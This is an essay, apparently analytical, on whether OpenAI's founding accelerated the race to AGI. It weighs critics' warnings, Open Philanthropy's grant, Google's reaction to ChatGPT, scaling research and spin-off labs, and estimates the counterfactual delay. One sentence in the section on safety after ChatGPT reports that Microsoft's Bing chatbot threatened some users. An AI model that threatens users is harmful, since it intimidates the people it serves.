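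*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the idea, common among supporters of racing, that a race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. It rejects this partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. In 2015 Altman assumed that AI would be developed anyway. He may have been right, but starting a competitor could still affect how fast and how carefully Google developed it.

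### Warnings about OpenAI

In 2017, soon after Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI, Ben Hoffman published *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, the most direct early argument against the lab. He considered two possibilities.

Hoffman thought that if OpenAI was doing research that could lead to superintelligence, its work made an arms race with DeepMind more likely. DeepMind had been comfortably ahead and could have stopped to check its work. With a credible competitor close behind DeepMind, each laboratory might fear that the other would release something dangerous first. Each would also trust its own judgment more than its rival's, so even two well-meaning teams could rush. By publishing its results, OpenAI would help create further competitors, some of them less concerned about safety. Hoffman referred readers to Slate Star Codex and Bostrom on this point.

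Hoffman thought it more likely that OpenAI's work had little to do with superintelligence. In that case, he argued, it was diverting money and attention from people working on the real problem. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI more than its recent grants to MIRI and three other safety organisations combined. Karnofsky would spend time on OpenAI's board, and newcomers looking for safety research would find a famous laboratory working mainly to make AI more powerful.

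The argument about DeepMind depends on a hard takeoff and on Google's willingness to let DeepMind use its lead to slow down, both of which are doubtful. The argument about diverted resources depends on neither, but it holds only if the money and talent would otherwise have gone to safety research. That is plausible for Open Philanthropy's money and less so for engineers leaving Google or Facebook.

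Hoffman admitted that OpenAI employed serious safety researchers and that sharing harmless research was good for the world. He also wrote that he had asked many people who worried about AI risk, and none would say, as their own opinion, that OpenAI as conceived was a good idea. One reader brought up the "unilateralist's curse". When any one of several groups can take a risky step alone, the group that is most overoptimistic about it is likely to act. This argument counts less against OpenAI than against DeepMind, which had already taken the step in 2010.

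Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had led MIRI, was much harsher. He wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" by ruining a "nascent spirit of cooperation". In terms of the race model, he was accusing the founders of raising *e* as well as *n*. He may have been thinking of meetings like the January 2015 conference, where Musk had discussed the dangers of AI with DeepMind's Shane Legg.

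Readers debated his claim in October 2021 in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*. Some doubted that the cooperation would have lasted. One wrote that countries have managed a little cooperation on nuclear weapons and carbon emissions, but that AI is cheaper to develop, changes faster and could bring a bigger advantage. Another reader agreed with Yudkowsky that OpenAI had made the race worse, but conceded that more laboratories would probably have appeared anyway. The same reader thought it would have been about as bad if OpenAI had come first and Musk had then founded DeepMind. On this view, the harm came from having a second laboratory and had little to do with OpenAI's character.

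They also disagreed about openness. One reader compared it to inspections under nuclear arms treaties, because a laboratory that knows what its rivals are doing, and that it can soon catch up, has less reason to panic. The reply was that leading laboratories could share information with each other without publishing it, since publishing would attract new competitors. Private sharing would keep most of the benefit, though laboratories that distrust each other may find public promises easier to check than private ones.

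### The case for joining the race

Defenders of OpenAI can reply that a race already existed. In the simplest version of the model, with *e* and µ both at 1, going from one team to two raises the risk from zero to 50%, but going from five to six raises it only from 80% to 83%. OpenAI's effect on the risk therefore depends heavily on how many laboratories were really competing in 2015. Hoffman saw DeepMind as far ahead of everyone else. If he was right, OpenAI increased the number of contenders from one to two. If Google Brain, Facebook, Baidu and other groups were also contenders, OpenAI would have made much less difference.

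A single leader has its own dangers. In the podcast episode *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Karnofsky gave the example of DeepMind's AlphaGo, which went within months from being unable to beat professional Go players to beating them easily. He said that if an AI system became that good at science as quickly, its owners might gain a frightening amount of power over everyone else.

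In the race model, this fear appears only as enmity, which makes teams reckless. A safe AI that obeys a tyrant counts as a success. The model therefore leaves out the founders' main reason for acting, but it also shows how that fear can mislead them. Suppose Google is the only team and would build AGI safely, but Musk thinks its success would be worthless (*e* = 1). If he starts a rival and µ = 1, he has a 50% chance of winning and, if he wins, a 50% chance that his AI is safe. His chance of the outcome he wants rises from zero to 25%, so he enters. For people who do not care which of them wins, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 50%. Whether he was right to enter depends on whether Google's success really would have been that bad.

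The most hopeful argument is that a careful laboratory can improve the others by showing that safety work is compatible with success and making that work more respectable. It can also give governments someone trustworthy to consult. But it has to be near the front to have this influence, and the closer it gets, the more reason its rivals have to hurry. A laboratory far behind puts little pressure on its rivals, but few people will copy it.

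Karnofsky still makes a version of this argument. In an October 2025 interview with Wiblin, he rejected the idea that AI developers are caught in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks Anthropic, where he now works, is managing to compete while putting safety first. Anthropic's strategy depends on this being possible, so he is not a neutral judge.

### Open Philanthropy's reasons for its grant

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI came with a board seat, which Karnofsky took. He told Wiblin and Harris that organisations devoted to safety could not do everything. Most ambitious researchers wanted to work at places like OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, so these laboratories strongly influenced whether the rest of the field saw safety as a respectable career. If very powerful AI seemed close, governments would turn to them for advice. The laboratories would also have to decide which results were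 too dangerous to publish.

A charity could not usually buy influence over a company like Google, but OpenAI did similar work and, as a nonprofit, accepted donations. Karnofsky wanted to use the board seat to argue for practices that would reduce the risks of AI. He said Open Philanthropy would judge the grant by whether OpenAI was becoming an organisation "really focused on safety". In early 2018 he was optimistic, despite "plenty of disagreements" with its leaders.

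This was a sensible reason to seek influence over an existing laboratory, but a much weaker reason to found one. It also made the grant hard to evaluate. Karnofsky thought it inappropriate for a board member to separate his own influence from what OpenAI did, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had become more careful because of him.

He defended the grant again in January 2023, in an interview with Patel, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He accepted that faster progress was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he guessed that without OpenAI another company would have done similar work and cared less about the risks. That is possible, but nobody can test it, and Google might have faced less pressure for several years before the other company appeared.

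Dustin Moskovitz, who funded the grant, thought critics were confusing two decisions. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without Open Philanthropy at "effectively 0%". He must be right, because OpenAI had announced itself more than a year before the grant. He thought that without the money, OpenAI would most likely have looked for investors and set up its for-profit company sooner.

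In the discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a critic replied that the grant could still have helped OpenAI succeed. The critic compared research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million each, where each ball has a 1% chance of being a breakthrough. A lab that can afford 100 draws has a 63% chance of at least one breakthrough, and 30 more draws raise that to 73%. A defender of the grant called this a bad analogy, having seen investors support another AI lab, Vicarious, for a good story and some smaller achievements. The defender added that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on "up to $1B" from its original funders.

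That last point is wrong in practice, since most of the billion never came. In 2018, when OpenAI was short of money, Open Philanthropy provided about a fifth of its donations. The grant probably did more to keep OpenAI going than Moskovitz's answer suggests, though it did not create the lab.

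## Judging whether the founding did speed up the race

OpenAI did very little to hurry its rivals for about its first three years, but it hurried them a great deal after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anyone who blames the founders for the race therefore has to connect their decision in 2015 with events seven years later, and show that another company would not soon have done much the same thing.

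### Google before and after ChatGPT

DeepMind immediately saw OpenAI as a competitor, but mainly for staff. Altman told Musk on launch day that DeepMind was planning its counteroffers "to try to kill it", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. There is no sign that DeepMind or Google Brain changed its research plans. DeepMind was already working on AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. *Book review* quotes Mallaby as writing that DeepMind's leaders dismissed OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence".

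Musk didn't think OpenAI was putting much pressure on Google either. Around the end of 2018, after he had left the board, he wrote that it was "not a serious counterweight to DeepMind/Google" and would only fall further behind, PC Gamer reported. He had quarrelled with OpenAI's leaders by then, but Google had little reason to take OpenAI more seriously than he did.

Google reacted very differently to ChatGPT. The New York Times reported that Google's managers declared a "code red" and that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, redirected several teams to speed up work on AI (cited in City AM, *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*). Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023 and announced the next month that it was merging Google Brain and DeepMind under Hassabis. Fortune (2026) attributes the merger to the rise of competitors such as ChatGPT.

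In another Fortune article (2026), Hassabis also gives a practical reason for the merger, saying that even Google "didn't have enough compute" for two separate efforts. The shortage might have forced a merger eventually, but it became urgent because Google suddenly wanted to train the best language model it could. Five months after ChatGPT appeared, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime." OpenAI almost certainly made its main rival hurry, since Google changed course within weeks and its own leaders name ChatGPT as a reason.

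### Pay and investment

OpenAI's recruiting in 2015 and 2016 raised pay for the researchers it wanted. But it bid for few people, and hiring in the field had already been expensive since Google bought Hinton's company in 2012.

Pay kept rising afterwards, but OpenAI was only one possible cause. AlphaGo's victory attracted worldwide attention, car companies were hiring the same specialists to work on self-driving vehicles, and deep learning was improving products that already made money. OpenAI's 2016 budget was too small to move the whole market. The salary figures from those years are too scattered to separate its effect from the others.

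ChatGPT probably affected pay and investment much more. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), including $10 billion in a deal made after ChatGPT came out. In June 2025, Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He had an interest in making Meta look desperate, but even a much smaller bonus would far exceed the sums that worried OpenAI's founders in 2016.

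### What rivals took from OpenAI's papers

OpenAI probably helped its rivals most with its evidence that language models improve predictably as they grow. This work built on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in June 2017. A transformer processes all the words of a passage at once instead of one after another. This suits graphics cards, so researchers could train much larger networks in the same time.

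A year later, Radford and his colleagues at OpenAI trained a transformer, GPT-1, to predict the next word in books. In October 2018 Google's researchers answered with BERT, another transformer, and made one version the same size as GPT-1 to compare the two. The table lists some of the larger models that followed.

| Date | Model | Developer | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | OpenAI | 117 million |
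| October 2018 | BERT | Google | 340 million |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion |
| April 2021 | PanGu-α | Huawei | 200 billion |
| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 billion |

In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI published measurements of how a model's error in predicting text depends on its number of weights, *N*. As long as the model had enough training data, the error was roughly proportional to *N* to the power of −0.076, so a model ten times larger had about 16% less error. The gain was modest but very regular, so a company could estimate how well a larger model would perform before paying to train it. GPT-3 followed four months later and could do many new tasks after seeing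 a few examples.

Other companies were building larger models before GPT-3. From GPT-2 to Turing-NLG, the largest model in the table grew about elevenfold in a year. At that pace, someone would have reached GPT-3's size around January 2021, eight months after OpenAI did. The true delay would probably have been longer, since GPT-2 helped set that pace and other companies took almost a year to match GPT-3's size even though its paper was available.

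Google and DeepMind took longer still. *Book review* says that DeepMind underestimated the importance of scale around 2019 and fell behind as a result. The Mainstream's *Demis Hassabis admits rivals scaled Google’s AI breakthrough faster* quotes Hassabis conceding that Google was "maybe" slow "to commercialise" the transformer "and scale it". Their delay makes it more likely that OpenAI showed its rivals something they would not have tried so soon.

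OpenAI's work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a program on people's choices between its answers, is a less clear case. OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method together in 2017. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI until early 2021, guesses that his work there on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI closer by only "a few days". Christiano (2023), *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, argues that other techniques worked nearly as well and that others would have adopted RLHF anyway. He was defending his own research, and readers disputed his estimate.

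One critic replied that no other laboratory working to make AI more capable had built its own RLHF system, except Anthropic, many of whose staff came from OpenAI. That was wrong about DeepMind, which described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022. But Geoffrey Irving, who helped lead that project, had earlier started OpenAI's work on applying RLHF to language models, so ideas moved between the laboratories through people as well as papers.

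In 2023 OpenAI stopped explaining how it built its best models, so its papers became less useful to rivals. Google and Anthropic still caught up with GPT-4 in about a year. By then they had plenty of experience, and ChatGPT had shown their investors that they might get their money back.

### Laboratories founded by former members

Four well-known AI companies have founders who used to belong to OpenAI.

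| Company | Year | Founders with a past at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and five others |
| xAI | 2023 | Elon Musk and some of his first researchers |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Daniel Levy |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | Mira Murati, John Schulman and others |

Anthropic is the best evidence for the claim that OpenAI multiplied its own competitors. Seven former OpenAI leaders formed it, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Several of them, including Dario Amodei, had worked on GPT-3, so they took with them experience that other companies lacked. In July 2026 Musk, who owned a competitor and had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, called it "obviously currently the leader in AI" (*Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*, Washington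 Examiner, 2026).

The link with xAI is weaker. Musk had been off OpenAI's board for five years when he announced the company in July 2023. It aimed to "understand the true nature of the universe", according to Pastis (2023), in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*. He could hire researchers from anywhere, so he did not need what he had learned at OpenAI to start a laboratory. xAI also has not led the field. All 11 of its other founders had left by May 2026, and its models trailed those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026).

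Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines have had less time to affect anyone. Murati had been OpenAI's chief technology officer, and both companies raised very large sums on their founders' reputations, which increased the money going into the field. Sutskever's company says it will build safe superintelligence before selling any products, partly to avoid commercial pressure. If it keeps to that plan, it could become another competitor without adding to the rush to release chatbots.

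Former Google employees have also founded laboratories. Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind co-founded Inflection AI in 2022, and researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded the French company Mistral in 2023. So some of OpenAI's founders and employees would probably have started companies even if they had spent those years at Google. But they would have known less about scaling language models, because OpenAI did that work first.

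### A world without OpenAI

A fair comparison imagines that OpenAI was never founded but that its researchers still worked in AI. Sutskever would probably have stayed at Google Brain, where he was happy, and Schulman might have gone to DeepMind. Google had the transformer and far more computers than OpenAI, so they might have built something like GPT-3 there. But someone at Google would have had to let them use a great deal of computing power on one model when many of the company's researchers doubted that scale was enough.

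Google also had a chatbot, which became famous in 2022 when one of the company's engineers decided that it was sentient. NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* reported Pichai saying in October 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched it "maybe a few months down the line". He had reason to make Google sound close, but he also said that the chatbot still had many problems and would have been risky to release, so he might easily have put it off again.

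Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two engineers who had worked on Google's chatbot LaMDA, had already left the company because it would not release LaMDA. They opened their own chatbot service, Character.AI, to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Google did not declare a code red over Character.AI, as it later did over ChatGPT. The public would therefore have had chatbots even without ChatGPT, but the first one would not necessarily have started a race.

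People who have tried to quantify OpenAI's effect have asked different questions. In the comments on his essay, Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, considered only what would have happened if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Two readers of *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), an essay by the safety researcher Andrew Critch, considered rivals' releases and OpenAI's whole contribution to language models.

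| Source of estimate | Event to remove | What would come later | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pichai, 2025 | Release of ChatGPT | Google's chatbot | "A few months" |
| One reader of Critch, 2023 | Releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Releases by Google and others | About 6 months |
| Another reader of Critch, 2023 | OpenAI's bet on scale and RLHF | Abilities like ChatGPT's | 3 to 7 years |
| Christiano, 2023 | Release of ChatGPT | Powerful AI | 1 to 4 weeks |
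| Habryka, 2023 | Release of ChatGPT | Powerful AI | 8 to 16 weeks |

Christiano and Habryka based their estimates on investment. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment, or 2% to 5% of the year's total of $200 billion to $500 billion. If progress were proportional to spending, that would produce one to two and a half weeks of additional progress over the year. Habryka thought the true effect was several times larger, because this money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment and because Google and Microsoft might start racing.

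They made these guesses only weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Since then Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have more than doubled their capital spending, largely to build data centres for AI. Some of that would have happened anyway as models improved, but if ChatGPT caused even a small part of it, both estimates are too low.

The estimate of three to seven years depends on what limits progress. The reader who made it contrasted two simplified worlds. In one, AGI arrives when computing becomes cheap enough, so OpenAI could not bring it forward. It could only make earlier systems such as GPT-3 available sooner, which would give safety researchers something to study. In the other, AGI depends on a series of discoveries, and anyone who makes one early brings AGI closer. The reader thought the real world was more like the second, but was not confident in the number.

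The growth in model sizes suggests a lower figure. GPT-3 came at least eight months early, and probably more than a year early. ChatGPT then came some months before Google would have released a competitor, though GPT-3 had already influenced Google's 2022 models. It therefore seems plausible that something like ChatGPT would have arrived one to three years later without OpenAI. The delay to AGI would have been shorter, because chips would have kept improving and latecomers could have used them to catch up.

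Forecasts have changed much more than this, but they are poor evidence about OpenAI's effect. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Alexander (2023) noted that the date for superintelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved from 2043 to 2031 in about a year. He thought this was partly an overreaction. Forecasters may also have moved the date because ChatGPT made them realise how far AI had already come, not because OpenAI had brought superintelligence twelve years closer.

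### The founding, the Microsoft money and ChatGPT

The founding was only the first of several decisions that led to these effects. In 2015 the founders set up a laboratory with donated money and no products. By the end of 2018 it had published useful tools but was short of money. If it had kept relying on donations, it could not have paid for GPT-3, and its competitors would have had little reason to hurry.

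Microsoft's first investment, $1 billion in July 2019, made the larger models possible. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Microsoft's computers and published it in May 2020. The bet on scale therefore depended at least as much on the decision to accept investors as on the founding.

Even then, OpenAI could have kept its chatbot in the laboratory, as Google did. According to *Book review*, OpenAI released ChatGPT rather hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. If this is right, OpenAI hurried because of a company that its former employees had founded. Mallaby writes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled".

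None of this could have happened without the founding, but it also could not have happened without Google's decision to publish the transformer, so being necessary makes the founders only weakly responsible. They are more responsible than Google's researchers because they intended to compete. Altman's plan in June 2015 was to build the first general AI, and a laboratory that succeeds at that will alarm its rivals however it is funded.

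### What the participants say

Musk now accepts part of the blame. In an interview with The Economist in July 2026, he said that creating OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention". He added that acceleration seemed inevitable, so he could either be sad about it or "join the club". The admission is unflattering, but the remark about joining also excuses his decision to start xAI. Fortune (2026) reported that in the same interview he suggested the leading companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety.

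William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, told the jury in April 2026 that what Musk ultimately cared about was winning the AI race with Google, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Altman does not present the founding as a mistake. OpenAI argued in 2023 that "a gradual transition" to AGI was better than a sudden one, and that releasing weaker systems gave people time to adapt. Altman again stressed the value of real-world experience with AI in *Ten years*, an essay for OpenAI's anniversary. He runs the company that sells these systems, so one would expect him to defend releasing them. In February 2023, he also wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", partly by getting people interested in AGI and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky, who had been trying to warn people about AGI, regards the founding of OpenAI as a disaster.

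In August 2025, while running one of OpenAI's biggest competitors, Hassabis told The Guardian that he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer and used it for more projects like AlphaFold, his team's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. That is hard to reconcile with his regret that Google was slow to commercialise the transformer. Both may be sincere, since someone can dislike a race and still want to win it. In April 2026 he said that safe AGI mattered more than the commercial race (Fortune, 2026). But Mallaby told Axios that the "classic criticism" of Hassabis is that he is too consumed with winning (*How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, 2026). That criticism makes it doubtful that DeepMind would have moved slowly if left alone.

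Sutskever has said less about the race itself than about what the companies in it are working on. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he complained that the success of scaling had led everyone to do the same thing. He had promoted scaling more than almost anyone, but he now leads a laboratory that needs investors to believe in new research ideas.

Historians disagree about how much depended on OpenAI. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) treats the industry's reliance on enormous models as a choice that OpenAI made and others followed. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), emphasises his gift for raising money and making deals, which fits the view that the 2019 investment mattered more than the launch. Mallaby leans towards the view that a race was inevitable. The reviewer in *Book review* is unconvinced, because China is the usual explanation for why nobody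 could have stopped the race, yet much of Mallaby's book describes Musk and Altman starting one for reasons that had nothing to do with China.

### Faster, less safe or both

Faster progress and less safety need separate grades. The grades below refer to the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect.

| Way OpenAI could affect the race | Evidence of faster progress | Evidence of less safety |
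|---|---|---|
| Competition with Google, 2015 to 2018 | Weak | Weak |
| Competition after ChatGPT | Strong | Moderate |
| Hiring and pay before ChatGPT | Weak | Very weak |
| Published work on language models | Strong | Mixed |
| Laboratories founded by former members | Moderate | Mixed |

The main evidence that companies became less careful about safety after ChatGPT is what they were willing to release. Pichai thought there was "a lot of risk" in putting out Google's chatbot in 2022, yet Google released Bard less than four months after ChatGPT. In February 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, that threatened some users. These systems were too weak to do much harm, so their release is better evidence of the companies' patience than of how they would handle a really dangerous one.

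Stuart Russell testified in a December 2025 deposition that Hassabis had told him the companies were in a race "that they couldn't pull out of", according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. This is second-hand, and Russell was Musk's expert witness, but it is a striking remark from the head of a leading laboratory. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* presents a model of such a trap, in which firms above a certain number keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to do it more harm than good. If the real industry works this way, the laboratories that came out of OpenAI could make the race more dangerous even if their founders are unusually careful.

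OpenAI may also have made AI safer in some respects. Critch thought in May 2023 that it had reduced the risk overall, because its products let the public discuss AI in concrete terms. Safety researchers could study ChatGPT's faults instead of guessing what a future system might be like. One reader argued that much of the earlier work had rested on wrong assumptions about how AI would behave, so losing a few years of it did little harm. *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* imagines that, without the safety-minded laboratories, language models take over office work in 2025 and nobody discusses catastrophic risks. The story is invented, but it illustrates how slower progress might also have come with less discussion of the risks.

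Some defenders of OpenAI go further and argue that hurrying early leaves more time later. They say that if researchers find most of the easy improvements now, progress will then depend on building larger data centres, which takes years and is hard to hide. If those improvements are left for later, a dangerous system might find them all at once and suddenly become much more capable. Alexander doubted this argument in 2023 because it works only if companies use the extra time for safety. He also noted that neither DeepMind nor OpenAI had kept a lead large enough to let it proceed more cautiously.

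OpenAI made one promise that could reduce the danger. Its 2018 Charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful, well-intentioned project that comes close to AGI first. Typically, this would apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies, and it has competed hard with Anthropic despite the promise.

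Anthropic's founders reasoned much as OpenAI's had, and face similar criticism. In November 2026, signatories of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, criticised Anthropic for warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Anthropic can reply, as Altman did in 2015, that others will build the technology anyway and that a careful company should be among the leaders.

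Governments have adopted the same reasoning. In September 2026, people at the leading laboratories were asking for someone to slow the race. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, refused, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).
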